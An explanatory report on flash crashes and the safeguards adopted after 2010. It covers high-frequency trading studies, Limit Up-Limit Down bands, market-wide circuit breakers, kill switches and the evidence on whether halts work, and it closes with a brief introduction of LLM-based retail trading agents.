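Extreme rises were as frequent as extreme falls in this study, and nearly as frequent in most of the others. A thin order book can explain that symmetry more easily than panic can, because either buy or sell orders may be scarce, whereas panicking investors mostly sell.

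The evidence is less reassuring for sudden price movements in many shares at once. *Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets* (Calcagnile, Bormetti and colleagues, 2015) examined 140 heavily traded US shares for each year from 2001 to 2013, looking for jumps, defined as one-minute price movements of more than four times a share's recent volatility. Jumps became less frequent over the period, but minutes in which large numbers of the shares jumped together became up to ten times as frequent as in 2001.

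In 2001 these joint jumps clustered around economic announcements. By 2013 they were scattered across the day, and in every year scheduled news preceded fewer than half of them. Calcagnile and colleagues fitted a model in which each joint jump raises the chance of another over the next few minutes. In the fitted model, earlier jumps account for 85% of the activity and outside causes for 15%. The 85% may overstate feedback, because a surprise announcement or a run of related reports also produces jumps in clusters, and the study's news records contained only scheduled economic releases.

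*Through stormy seas*, a BIS working paper by Aliyev, Aquilina and colleagues (2024), found a comparable split in the cost of trading. It uses more than 2 billion observations of the spread, the gap between the best bid and offer, starting as early as 1996 and ending in 2023. Average spreads fell almost everywhere, but spreads in US and Japanese shares and in government bonds became more skewed, with long quiet periods and occasional sudden widening.

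An average spread can be misleading. In one hypothetical market, the spread is 2 cents half the time and 4 cents the other half, for an average of 3 cents. In another, it is 1 cent for 99 minutes out of every 100 and 51 cents for the remaining minute, for an average of 1.5 cents. Traders who can wait pay less in the second market, but those who have to trade during the expensive minute pay far more. Aliyev and colleagues estimate that the added skewness in spreads costs investors in US shares about $400 million a year if 20% of trading is urgent, and up to $1 billion if 30% is.

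In shares, more algorithmic trading was correlated with lower average spreads and more skewness, but this does not show that it caused either. Skewness is also measured relative to ordinary variation, which shrank over the same years, so higher skewness does not necessarily mean that the worst moments were worse than in the 1990s. In currencies, programs do much of the trading but skewness showed no lasting rise, which is a counterexample to the idea that automation by itself raises skewness.

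### Do fast traders help or withdraw?

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used records that identify HFTs to test their role directly. It defined an extreme movement as one among the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes. On average, HFTs traded against these movements, buying what other traders were rushing to sell. The study found little evidence that HFTs caused the movements.

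An early draft, which used Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009, concluded more broadly that HFTs help to stabilise markets in unstable periods, according to *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*. The published version found that HFTs helped in small accidents but took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares moved sharply at the same time. These simultaneous moves most resemble the events of 6 May 2010, and Calcagnile and colleagues found that they were becoming more frequent.

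Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) disagree even about single shares. Using 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010, they found that HFTs made 1.5-second crashes significantly worse, while slower traders helped support prices. The different time windows might explain part of the conflict, because a firm that sells for one second and buys for the next nine would look harmful over 1.5 seconds but helpful over ten.

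### What speed adds

The crash of 1987 shows that a selling loop can form without fast computers. Speed also doesn't explain why shares now jump together more often. To allow for the slower market of 2001, Calcagnile and colleagues compared joint jumps within five minutes that year with joint jumps within one minute in 2013. Jumps of at least 30 shares were still more common in 2013. More likely reasons are that traders use similar strategies, or that trading in index funds and futures moves many shares at once.

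Speed takes away the chance to intervene. Nobody can stop an event that lasts half a second, whereas the trader at Citigroup cancelled the order when less than 1% of it had been sold. But time helps only people who understand what is going wrong. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, and while trying to fix the problem they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. In 1987 officials and fund managers had a whole day and still did not stop the crash.

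Very fast events also tend to do less lasting damage to prices, though prices recover less reliably than the term "flash crash" implies. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the miniature events had almost reversed after one trade, but about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the movement after dozens of trades.

The greatest danger may be that some traders act much faster than others. On 6 May 2010, programs could sell within milliseconds, but many of the investors willing to hold shares for months needed minutes to notice the low prices and decide to buy. If everyone had been equally slow, more of those investors would have been there to buy during the selling.

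## What safeguards were adopted, and how does each work?

The E-mini already had an automatic safeguard on 6 May 2010, which paused trading for five seconds just before prices began to recover. Durkin (2013), CME Group's chief operating officer, told the CFTC that CME had introduced this safeguard, along with maximum order sizes and daily price limits, well before 2008 and without any regulator asking for them. Individual shares had no safeguard that applied on every exchange, so most of the new US rules concern shares.

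### Pausing a single share

The New York Stock Exchange's own slowdown took effect when a share fell about 1–3% within 30 seconds. As Schapiro explained to the Senate Banking Committee, other exchanges could then ignore New York's bids and trade at lower prices.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual stocks. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, its listing exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes, and all other US exchanges had to stop trading it too. According to the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, the listing exchange could extend the pause if buy and sell orders were still far out of balance. In September the SEC expanded the trial to cover the 1,000 or so largest companies and some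 exchange-traded funds.

These breakers reacted only to trades that had already happened. If a share ran out of bids, someone could still sell it for one cent before the pause began. A single mistaken trade could also stop trading in a share that had nothing wrong with it.

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the SEC approved on 31 May 2012 and made permanent in 2019, prevents the extreme trade itself. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules. For a $100 share in a large company, they work like this:

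1. **Reference price.** The system averages the prices of trades over the previous five minutes. Here the average is $100.
2. **Price band.** For shares in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, and for most actively traded funds, the band is 5% either side of the reference price, or $95 to $105. For other shares above $3 it is 10%. No exchange may execute a trade outside the band.
3. **Limit state.** Heavy selling uses up the bids, and the lowest offer drops to $95. This starts a 15-second limit state, in which people can still trade at $95. If buyers take everything offered at that price, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues.
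4. **Pause.** If the offers at $95 are still there after 15 seconds, trading stops everywhere for five minutes.
5. **Reopening auction.** The listing exchange collects orders and looks for the single price at which the most shares would trade.

According to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*, the opening price in the auction after a market-wide halt must be within 5% of the last sale, so a share that last sold at $95 can't reopen below $90.25. If sellers would push the price lower, the exchange waits another five minutes and lowers the limit to $85.50. A share can still fall a long way on bad news, but in steps that give buyers time to respond.

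About one limit state in nine led to a pause in 2025. In the rest, buyers arrived or sellers withdrew within the 15 seconds.

Because the reference price follows the market, LULD limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. The system updates the reference price when the five-minute average has moved by at least 1%, and keeps each new one for at least 30 seconds. If the $100 share falls steadily by $1 a minute, it trades at $90 after ten minutes, but the average of the last five minutes is about $92.50, so the price is still well inside the band. If it falls by $3 a minute instead, it reaches the edge of the band in less than two minutes.

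LULD therefore targets the second crisis on 6 May, in single shares and funds. A share that fell only as fast as the indices, which lost 5–6% in four and a half minutes, would probably have stayed within its band. But Accenture could not have traded at one cent. With a reference price of $40, its lowest permitted price would have been $38, and the SEC requires the public data feeds to mark any bid below the band as non-executable. A band can't supply buyers, though, so an investor whose stop-loss order would once have sold at one cent may now be unable to sell until the auction.

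### Halting the whole market

A separate set of circuit breakers stops trading in all shares at once. Those in force in 2010 dated from 1998, and the SEC approved their replacements on the same day as LULD.

| | On 6 May 2010 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow Jones Industrial Average | S&P 500 |
| First level | 10% fall: one hour's halt before 2:00 p.m., 30 minutes from 2:00 to 2:30, none later | 7% fall: 15 minutes' halt before 3:25 p.m., none later |
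| Second level | 20% fall: two hours, one hour or the rest of the day, depending on the time | 13% fall: 15 minutes' halt before 3:25 p.m., none later |
| Third level | 30% fall: rest of the day | 20% fall: rest of the day |

The Dow's greatest fall on 6 May, 9.16%, triggered nothing, because after 2:30 only a 20% fall counted.

The S&P 500 fell by at least 7% in the Flash Crash, so the current 7% rule would have halted trading, but only after much of the fall was over. The Dow was down only 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and reached its low at 2:47, so the halt would have begun between those times. It would still have prevented many of the extreme trades in single shares, including Accenture's one-cent trade at 2:47:54. But it would also have stopped people from buying during the recovery, until about 3 p.m.

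Futures and options exchanges halt as well, so sellers can't turn to those markets instead. Each of the lower two levels can stop trading only once a day, so if the market reopens after a 7% fall and the total fall then reaches 12%, trading continues. Every stock reopens through an auction, and on the New York Stock Exchange a person may run it when the orders are hard to match. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), those manual auctions may happen after the 15-minute halt ends.

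### Weaker protection at night

These rules cover regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and other exchanges scheduled overnight trading to start at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026. The exchanges would then close for only one hour each weekday evening. Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026.

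Few traders are active at night, so there are few bids, and the exchanges warn of "sudden, unanticipated price movements similar to the 'Flash Crash'" (FindKnowDo, *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore adds price bands for the new overnight hours as an interim measure while the exchanges collect data.

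The overnight band uses two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., to allow for news released in the evening. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. is at $104, it can trade anywhere from $80 to $124.80 all night. Here is how the rules apply over a full day to a large company's share with a reference price of $100 throughout.

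| Hours (Eastern) | LULD price band | Automatic pause in the share | Market-wide halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00–9:30 a.m. | None | No | No |
| 9:30 a.m.–3:35 p.m. | $95–$105 | Yes | Yes, but only for a 20% fall from 3:25 |
| 3:35–4:00 p.m. | $90–$110 | Yes | Only for a 20% fall |
| 4:00–8:00 p.m. | None | No | No |
| 9:00 p.m.–4:00 a.m. | $80–$120 | No | No |

The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish their results before the market opens, and the exchanges didn't want limits based on the previous day to restrict price moves. The listing exchange can halt a share overnight if it sees a need, but the share then stays closed for the rest of that session. The SEC reasons that reopening is better when more traders are present. The band would still prevent a one-cent trade at night, but a share could fall almost 20% in a moment without a pause.

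### Checking orders before they reach the exchange

Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no effective checks. Schapiro pointed out that every filter in a high-frequency trader's program slows it down, so a firm that added safeguards on its own risked losing trades to firms that didn't.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), known as the Market Access Rule, requires brokers to block two kinds of order automatically. The first is an order that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. If the limit is $50 million and the customer has used $49 million, the system must reject an order for another $2 million. The second is an order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it duplicates earlier orders.

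The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker to keep these financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The certification partly addresses the problem of many hands, because when a customer's program floods an exchange with faulty orders, an identifiable person has already vouched for the system that should have stopped them.

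The rule applies when orders are entered, which is where the 2010 sale began, but it would not have prevented that sale because it covers securities, not futures. Even an identical rule for futures would probably have let the orders through, since each was small and the customer could afford them. The rule also does not require large sellers to limit how fast they sell, and the mutual fund company's instructions set no such limit. It is a better defence against malfunctioning software, but only if firms comply. It was already in force when Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012, but the firm had not complied with it.

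### Kill switches

A kill switch immediately stops the activity of one participant or one system. On an exchange, it typically cancels all of a firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones. Several exchanges introduced or expanded kill switches after Knight's losses. The firm itself, the broker that guarantees its trades or the exchange's staff can use the switch, depending on the exchange. Some systems activate it automatically when the firm's exposure passes a set limit.

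A kill switch could have stopped the sell program on 6 May 2010, but only if someone had first identified the program as a problem. Other traders and the exchange saw only a stream of small, legitimate orders. Stopping the program would also have left the hedge unfinished.

Kill switches work well when one program is causing trouble and the rest of the market can do without it, but they can make a shortage of bids worse. The trading firms' automatic pauses that afternoon were in effect kill switches that the firms used on themselves.

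### Stub quotes and cancelled trades

In November 2010 the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes, the placeholder bids and offers that made one-cent trades possible. Market makers in the larger shares had to keep their quotes within 8% of the best price on any exchange for most of the day (SEC, 2010). If the best bid was $40, a market maker's own bid had to be at least $36.80. The gap could then widen by another 1.5 percentage points before the market maker had to replace the bid. For shares outside the circuit-breaker trial, the limit was 30%.

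A market maker who would rather not trade can still meet this requirement by bidding for a few shares near the limit. The limit depends on the best bid, so it moves down as other bids disappear. The ban removed the most absurd prices but didn't restore the old duty to support the market. It also didn't apply to fast traders who had never registered as market makers.

Regulators also changed the rules for cancelling trades. In events affecting five or more securities, the guideline had been to cancel trades priced 10% away from the last normal price, but exchanges could choose a larger threshold. They chose 60% after the crash, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) explains. The new rules fixed the thresholds in advance. In an event affecting more than 20 securities where no circuit breaker applied, exchanges would cancel trades at least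 30% away from the earlier price (SEC, 2010).

If two investors sold $50 shares, one at $20.00 and the other at $20.50, both would now get their shares back. The new cutoff is $35, so someone who sells at $35.10 still bears the loss. Any cutoff excludes some trades that are very close to it. The change mainly helps buyers, who can now work out during a crash which of their purchases will stand.

### Europe's rules on testing algorithms

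The European Union regulates the programs themselves more closely. Its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. A firm must test a new trading algorithm away from the live market before using it, and check that the algorithm won't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm then introduces the algorithm with preset limits, such as a maximum number of orders. Each year the firm must check that its systems could handle twice the highest message traffic and trading volume of the previous six months. It must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its orders on every venue.

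Required testing for disorderly trading might have revealed the problem with the 9% rule, because a simulation with ten times the usual volume would have shown how much the sale sped up. Testing programs one at a time is less informative about chain reactions, since each of the ten selling agents in the earlier example would have passed.

MiFID II also requires a firm whose algorithms regularly act as market makers to sign an agreement with the trading venue, committing it to quote for at least half of each day's trading hours. A firm that had quoted all morning could still stop for 20 minutes in the afternoon and comply. The obligation lapses in exceptional circumstances, which include volatility extreme enough to trigger halts in most of a venue's instruments.

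### A single record for investigators

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail so that investigators wouldn't again have to work from inconsistent records, as they did in 2010. It links each order to a customer and tracks it from entry through every change, transfer, cancellation and trade. SEC chair Mary Schapiro had hoped to see most of this information in real time, but firms don't have to report it until the next morning. The trail can therefore help investigators explain a crash or find manipulation afterward, but it can't help them stop a crash in progress.

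The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not have captured the 2010 E-mini sale or the hot-potato trading that followed. Investigators would still have had to match it with separate records from CME.

The future of the Consolidated Audit Trail is uncertain. The SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the cost had passed $248 million by 2025, according to Katten's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. Later savings cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the method for sharing the cost, though the system itself survived, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC began a full review in April 2026, and on 20 November it proposed repealing the 2012 rule and reorganising how the system is run and funded, Newsroom America reported.

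### Proposals to slow trading itself

These measures do not stop traders from competing on speed in ordinary trading. Some exchanges have added speed bumps, which briefly delay incoming orders. The US exchange IEX sends orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives IEX time to update certain prices before the fastest traders can take advantage of old ones, but the delay is too short for people to react. The most intense hot-potato trading on 6 May lasted 14 seconds, 40,000 times as long as the delay.

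The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a bigger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). A continuous market handles orders one at a time, so being a millionth of a second faster can be worth money. When the E-mini's price jumps, for example, a market maker in SPY tries to cancel its old quotes while many other firms try to trade against them. The market maker usually loses because only one of those firms has to be faster. It protects itself by quoting worse prices or smaller quantities, which makes the order book thinner.

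Under their proposal, the exchange would instead collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and match them all in one auction at a single price. These frequent batch auctions would remove the advantage HFTs had on 6 May when they took the last bids at each price. In the earlier example, an HFT sold to the last 100 bids at 1,080 points just ahead of a pension fund with 50 contracts to sell. In a batch auction, all 150 contracts would be for sale together, so both would sell at the next price down and the HFT would gain nothing by being early. If the HFT stayed out for that reason, the fund would sell its 50 contracts at 1,080.

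Replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions could make an order book deeper before a crash and reduce the damage from HFTs' ordinary trading. But ten auctions a second would not have given anyone time to think during the Flash Crash. The E-mini's fall between 2:32 and the pause would have taken about 8,000 auctions. Auctions several seconds apart would come closer to CME's pause, but investors would have to wait for every trade, even on ordinary days. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

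## Have the circuit breakers worked?

Whether circuit breakers have worked depends on what they are expected to do. Several turbulent days since 2010 have tested them. The evidence is fairly good that they prevent trades at absurd prices and mixed on whether they calm a frightened market. It gives almost no support to the claim that they deal with whatever made prices fall.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

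LULD had its first market-wide test on Monday 24 August 2015. Share prices had dropped in Asia, and when US exchanges opened at 9:30 a.m., the E-mini and the S&P 500 fund SPY were both about 5% below Friday's close. The fall therefore began with news, unlike the one in 2010. SPY was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had regained its opening price by 9:40, according to the SEC's summary of the day, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints.

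LULD paused trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, nearly all of them funds, and 220 were in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses, while one fund had 11. More than half of the pauses were repeats in the same security. Nadig (2015) pointed out in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of all pauses came while prices were rising from their lows.

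The reopening auctions probably caused many of the repeats. NYSE Arca, the funds' main exchange, only let an auction set a price within a certain range of the last price, called a collar. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $95 a share, the fund itself has fallen to $70, and the collar and the LULD band are both 5%. Buyers would pay up to $95, but the auction can't go above $73.50. The unfilled buy orders then enter ordinary trading and push the price to the top of the new band, at about $77.20, which starts another pause. At that rate the fund needs four pauses, or at least 20 minutes, to get back to $95.

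### Funds without reliable prices

Market makers value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. That morning many of those prices were missing, because the New York Stock Exchange opened some shares by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed. Hubert De Jesus of the fund manager BlackRock said at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) that the missing prices made funds harder to value, and that trading pauses kept arbitrageurs from trading a fund and its holdings together. Arbitrageurs also couldn't be sure that the exchanges would let their trades stand.

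The missing prices also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from tripping. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 should halt the whole market, but the official index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. If shares making up half of such an index are down 8% and the rest haven't opened, the index shows a fall of only 4%. The official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, although at current prices the shares in SPY were down 8% at worst.

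Missing prices can't be the whole explanation. A large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 held only shares that had opened on time, yet Nadig notes that it traded at as deep a discount as one of the main S&P 500 funds. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traces the pauses to a spike in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. In the opening minutes, the quantity of exchange-traded products on offer near the best prices was more than 90% below normal.

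Stacey Cunningham, the New York Stock Exchange's chief operating officer, told the same SEC meeting that market makers had backed away because they feared they would be unable to hedge, with the E-mini at its own price limit and a market-wide halt apparently close. They also remembered the thousands of trades that exchanges had cancelled in 2010. Many had new risk systems, installed to comply with the Market Access Rule, that briefly took them out of the market. Several safeguards that regulators had adopted or kept after the Flash Crash thus helped to recreate the shortage of bids that had made the crash so severe, even though each safeguard worked as its designers intended.

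The damage was uneven even among three funds that track the S&P 500. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that two of them, SPY and a Vanguard fund, followed the E-mini fairly closely, with spreads about six times their usual width. Trading in the third, a BlackRock iShares fund, paused twice, and between the pauses its spread rose to more than 250 times the average. All three hold essentially the same shares, so news about companies can't explain the difference. The first pause may have driven market makers away from the iShares fund, or they may have caused the pause by leaving earlier.

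### Did the price bands prevent extreme trades?

There were no trades on 24 August like the one-cent trades of 2010, and exchanges did not have to cancel thousands of trades afterward. This is the clearest success of the new rules, although the ban on stub quotes also helped.

Many investors still sold at very poor prices. The financial adviser Theodore Feight had placed stop-loss orders to sell his clients' holdings after a 15% fall, and InvestmentNews reports that the holdings sold at losses of about 30%. Just after the opening, the bands were also looser than they appeared. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below Friday's close, and LULD paused trading in only one of them. Daniel Gray of the SEC's staff explained that the way the bands were calculated allowed some of these shares to lose 15% or 16% within a minute.

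The exchanges then changed how trading restarts. Previously, other venues could resume trading in a share ten minutes after a pause began, even if its listing exchange had not reopened it. Under an amendment described in the Federal Register (2017), they must normally wait for the listing exchange, and nobody may trade until new price bands are in place. NYSE Arca also began to extend a pause when many orders remained unfilled, and to widen the collar in the direction of those orders. In the example above, the exchange would now keep raising the $73.50 limit until the auction could match the buyers with sellers. ICI, which represents investment funds, had called for coordinated reopenings like these in *Traders, Start Your Engines*, though it thought the halts themselves had worked.

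Some evidence suggests that the change helped. After the market-wide halts of March 2020, funds on exchanges that extended their auctions were less likely to hit another LULD pause than funds on Nasdaq, which did not yet extend its own, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). But the exchanges list different funds, which may explain part of the gap.

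LULD's record on more ordinary days is less impressive than its design suggests. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017), by the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty, compared it with the simpler single-stock circuit breakers it replaced. Large companies' shares had fewer pauses under LULD, but other shares had more. The number of cancelled trades, used as a stand-in for erroneous ones, did not fall overall. This measure is crude because exchanges cancel trades for many reasons. The study also can't show whether LULD is better than no protection, because it only compares LULD with another circuit breaker.

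Moise and Flaherty also found that prices tended to return to their earlier band after a pause. They infer that many pauses began because orders had briefly run out, which is the problem a pause is best suited to. It is unknown whether prices would have returned as quickly without the pause.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main share index paused trading, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker was triggered on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities quickly abolished it, as MIT Sloan recounts. On both days, prices kept falling after the pause until the index was down 7%. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examined price discovery, volatility and traders' behaviour on those two days and concluded that the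 breakers had failed.

The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5%, halted trading at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered the second threshold and closed the market for the day. The SEC's staff later concluded that the thresholds were far too low, because the Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. According to the MWCB Working Group, many people thought the second threshold may have added to the selling because it was so close to the first and would close the market early.

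In both cases, someone who needed to sell that day had good reason to hurry once trading resumed. After China's first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next morning. If many people sell early for this reason, they push prices closer to the level that triggers a halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that the prospect of a halt can make traders act sooner, and so make price movements larger. China's breaker failed in the way this theory predicts. However, Chinese prices had been falling steeply on and off since the previous summer, so they might have lost 7% on those days without any breaker. The abolition of the breaker doesn't show that it caused the falls, because the authorities would have had reason to drop an unpopular rule either way.

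### A model of the magnet effect

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive a magnet effect from borrowing. In their model, two groups of investors continuously trade a share and a safe bond. One group is more optimistic about the share and borrows to buy more of it. The price normally reflects both groups' views, weighted by their wealth. If it falls to a set threshold, trading stops for the rest of the day. Everyone knows this and will avoid any risk of losing everything. The mechanism works as follows:

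1. An optimist with borrowed money normally stays solvent by selling some shares as the price falls. That is impossible during a halt.
2. Optimists therefore want to be free of debt when trading stops, so they have to sell shares beforehand.
3. The pessimists must be willing to hold what the optimists give up. The price at the moment of the halt therefore has to equal the pessimists' valuation, however little of the market's wealth they own.
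4. Investors see this coming, so the price moves toward the pessimists' valuation as a halt becomes more likely. A given piece of bad news then lowers the price more than it would on a day when no halt was near.

For example, suppose the threshold is $93 and optimists own 90% of the wealth. After some bad news, optimists value the share at $99 and pessimists at $93. Without a circuit breaker, the price would be about $98.40, the weighted average. With one, trading stops because the pessimists' valuation has reached the threshold. The breaker turns a small fall into a 7% fall and a halt. The distortion is smaller when pessimists own more of the wealth. If each group owned half, the price without a breaker would be $96, which is closer to the threshold.

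In the model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold, trading volume surges, and large falls become more likely. Higher volatility raises the chance of a halt. For a price that moves at random with no trend, the chance of touching a level *d* points below within a given period is 2Φ(−*d*/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the price change over that period and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an index is one point above the threshold, the chance of a halt in the next ten minutes is about 5% when σ for that period is half a point, and about 32% when σ is one point.

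Chen and colleagues report that their empirical analysis supports these predictions. According to the abstract of a 2023 version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker's effect on investors' welfare depends on why they trade. Halting trades that usefully share risk makes investors worse off, while halting irrational speculation can make them better off.

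The model's halt lasts until the end of the day, as China's second one did. The first two US levels stop trading for only 15 minutes, so being unable to sell during the halt is much less risky for a borrower, who has less reason to sell beforehand. The mechanism should be weaker there but may not disappear, since few investors can be certain that trading will resume at a price that keeps them solvent.

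### Four halts in March 2020

The current US market-wide circuit breakers first halted trading when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. They did so four times, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7%, the first-level threshold.

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
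| 16 March 2020 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On each of these days, the index fell further after trading resumed. The MWCB Working Group nevertheless concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that second-to-second quote volatility fell after the reopening auctions and settled at about the level of other days that spring. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. In the following half hour, LULD usually paused more securities for rising too fast than for falling too fast.

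The exchanges that ran the halts wrote this report, with advice from trading firms and a large fund manager. The World Federation of Exchanges, which also found the halts effective, is an industry group with a similar interest in the answer. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares trading around the halts with a control group and finds more mixed effects. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after the market reopened, but so did trading volume, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study still concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Its results are compatible with the MWCB Working Group's if the market was rough just after a halt and then settled.

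Halts begin when the market is unusually turbulent, and such turbulence often fades on its own, so a simple before-and-after comparison credits the halt with calming that might have happened anyway. A better test would compare days when the S&P 500 fell just past the 7% threshold with days when it fell just short of it, but there are hardly any such days. Between LULD's introduction and the Working Group's report in March 2021, the index fell by 6% or more on only five days, and four of these had halts. On the fifth, 11 March 2020, the fall stopped at 6.07%. The next comparable fall came on 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, and the index closed about 6% down without a halt. Those two days at least show that a fall can come within a percentage point of the threshold and go no further.

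The Working Group saw no evidence of a magnet effect in March 2020. It argues that prices fell past 7% once trading resumed, and on 16 March turned back at 12.18%, short of the 13% threshold, so they don't seem to have been drawn to either level. This is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues, who predict that prices fall faster as a halt approaches, not that they settle at the threshold. The three morning halts are not very informative either, because overnight news had already taken prices most of the way to 7% before the market opened, and on 16 March regular trading had lasted only one second. Prices approached the threshold during normal trading only on 18 March, when they fell towards it over more than two hours with no sudden plunge at the end. This counts somewhat against a strong magnet effect in the US system, but it is a single case.

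### What halts leave untouched

The falls in March 2020 were caused by a pandemic, which no trading rule could have prevented. In 2015 part of the trouble came from the market itself, and Cunningham said that her exchange's proposed reforms mostly addressed the symptoms. She thought the deeper problem was that trading had spread across more than 40 alternative venues, leaving exchanges dependent on electronic market makers who are free to stop trading. A circuit breaker doesn't change that dependence, and market makers who fear being caught in a halt may stop trading sooner.

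### When a pause helps

A pause is most useful when there are willing buyers who need time to act. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market falls to bank runs, which are failures of coordination. In the earlier example of five market makers, each firm left because it feared being the only buyer. A reopening auction can reduce that fear because the exchange publishes how far buy and sell orders are out of balance, so a firm can see whether others are bidding. If the price has fallen because companies are worth less, the auction may still produce an orderly price, but a lower one.

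The threshold also needs to be well outside the range of ordinary price movements and some distance from the next threshold. If a halt is short, investors have less reason to sell before it starts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level, and finds in a model that this weakens the magnet effect. Traders would have no fixed price to trade ahead of, although they might still try to anticipate a halt by watching volatility.

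Closely linked markets also have to stop together. In March 2020, CME staff stopped trading in index futures by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged a total of about 4,400 futures and options contracts during these delays over the four days. But it can help if one market restarts before the others. After a 7% or 13% fall, CME now reopens the E-mini five minutes before shares can trade, so that investors have a current price for the whole market when they place orders for individual companies.

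Finally, people and programs have to be able to restart trading after a halt. Shares reopened fastest after the halt on 18 March, the fourth in ten days. The Working Group thought this was partly because firms had learned from the first three, but prices had also fallen more gradually that day, and every share was already trading when the halt began.

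## Do AI trading agents reproduce the problem?

The programs that traded on 6 May 2010 followed rules that their owners had fixed in advance. Since late May 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood have been able to use a different kind of program, an agent built on a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The customer sets aside an amount of money, and the agent can then trade it without a person approving each transaction. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reported that they had opened more than 150,000 by September. That is still a small number compared with Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. The service began with shares only, but Robinhood (2026) plans to add options, cryptocurrencies and futures.

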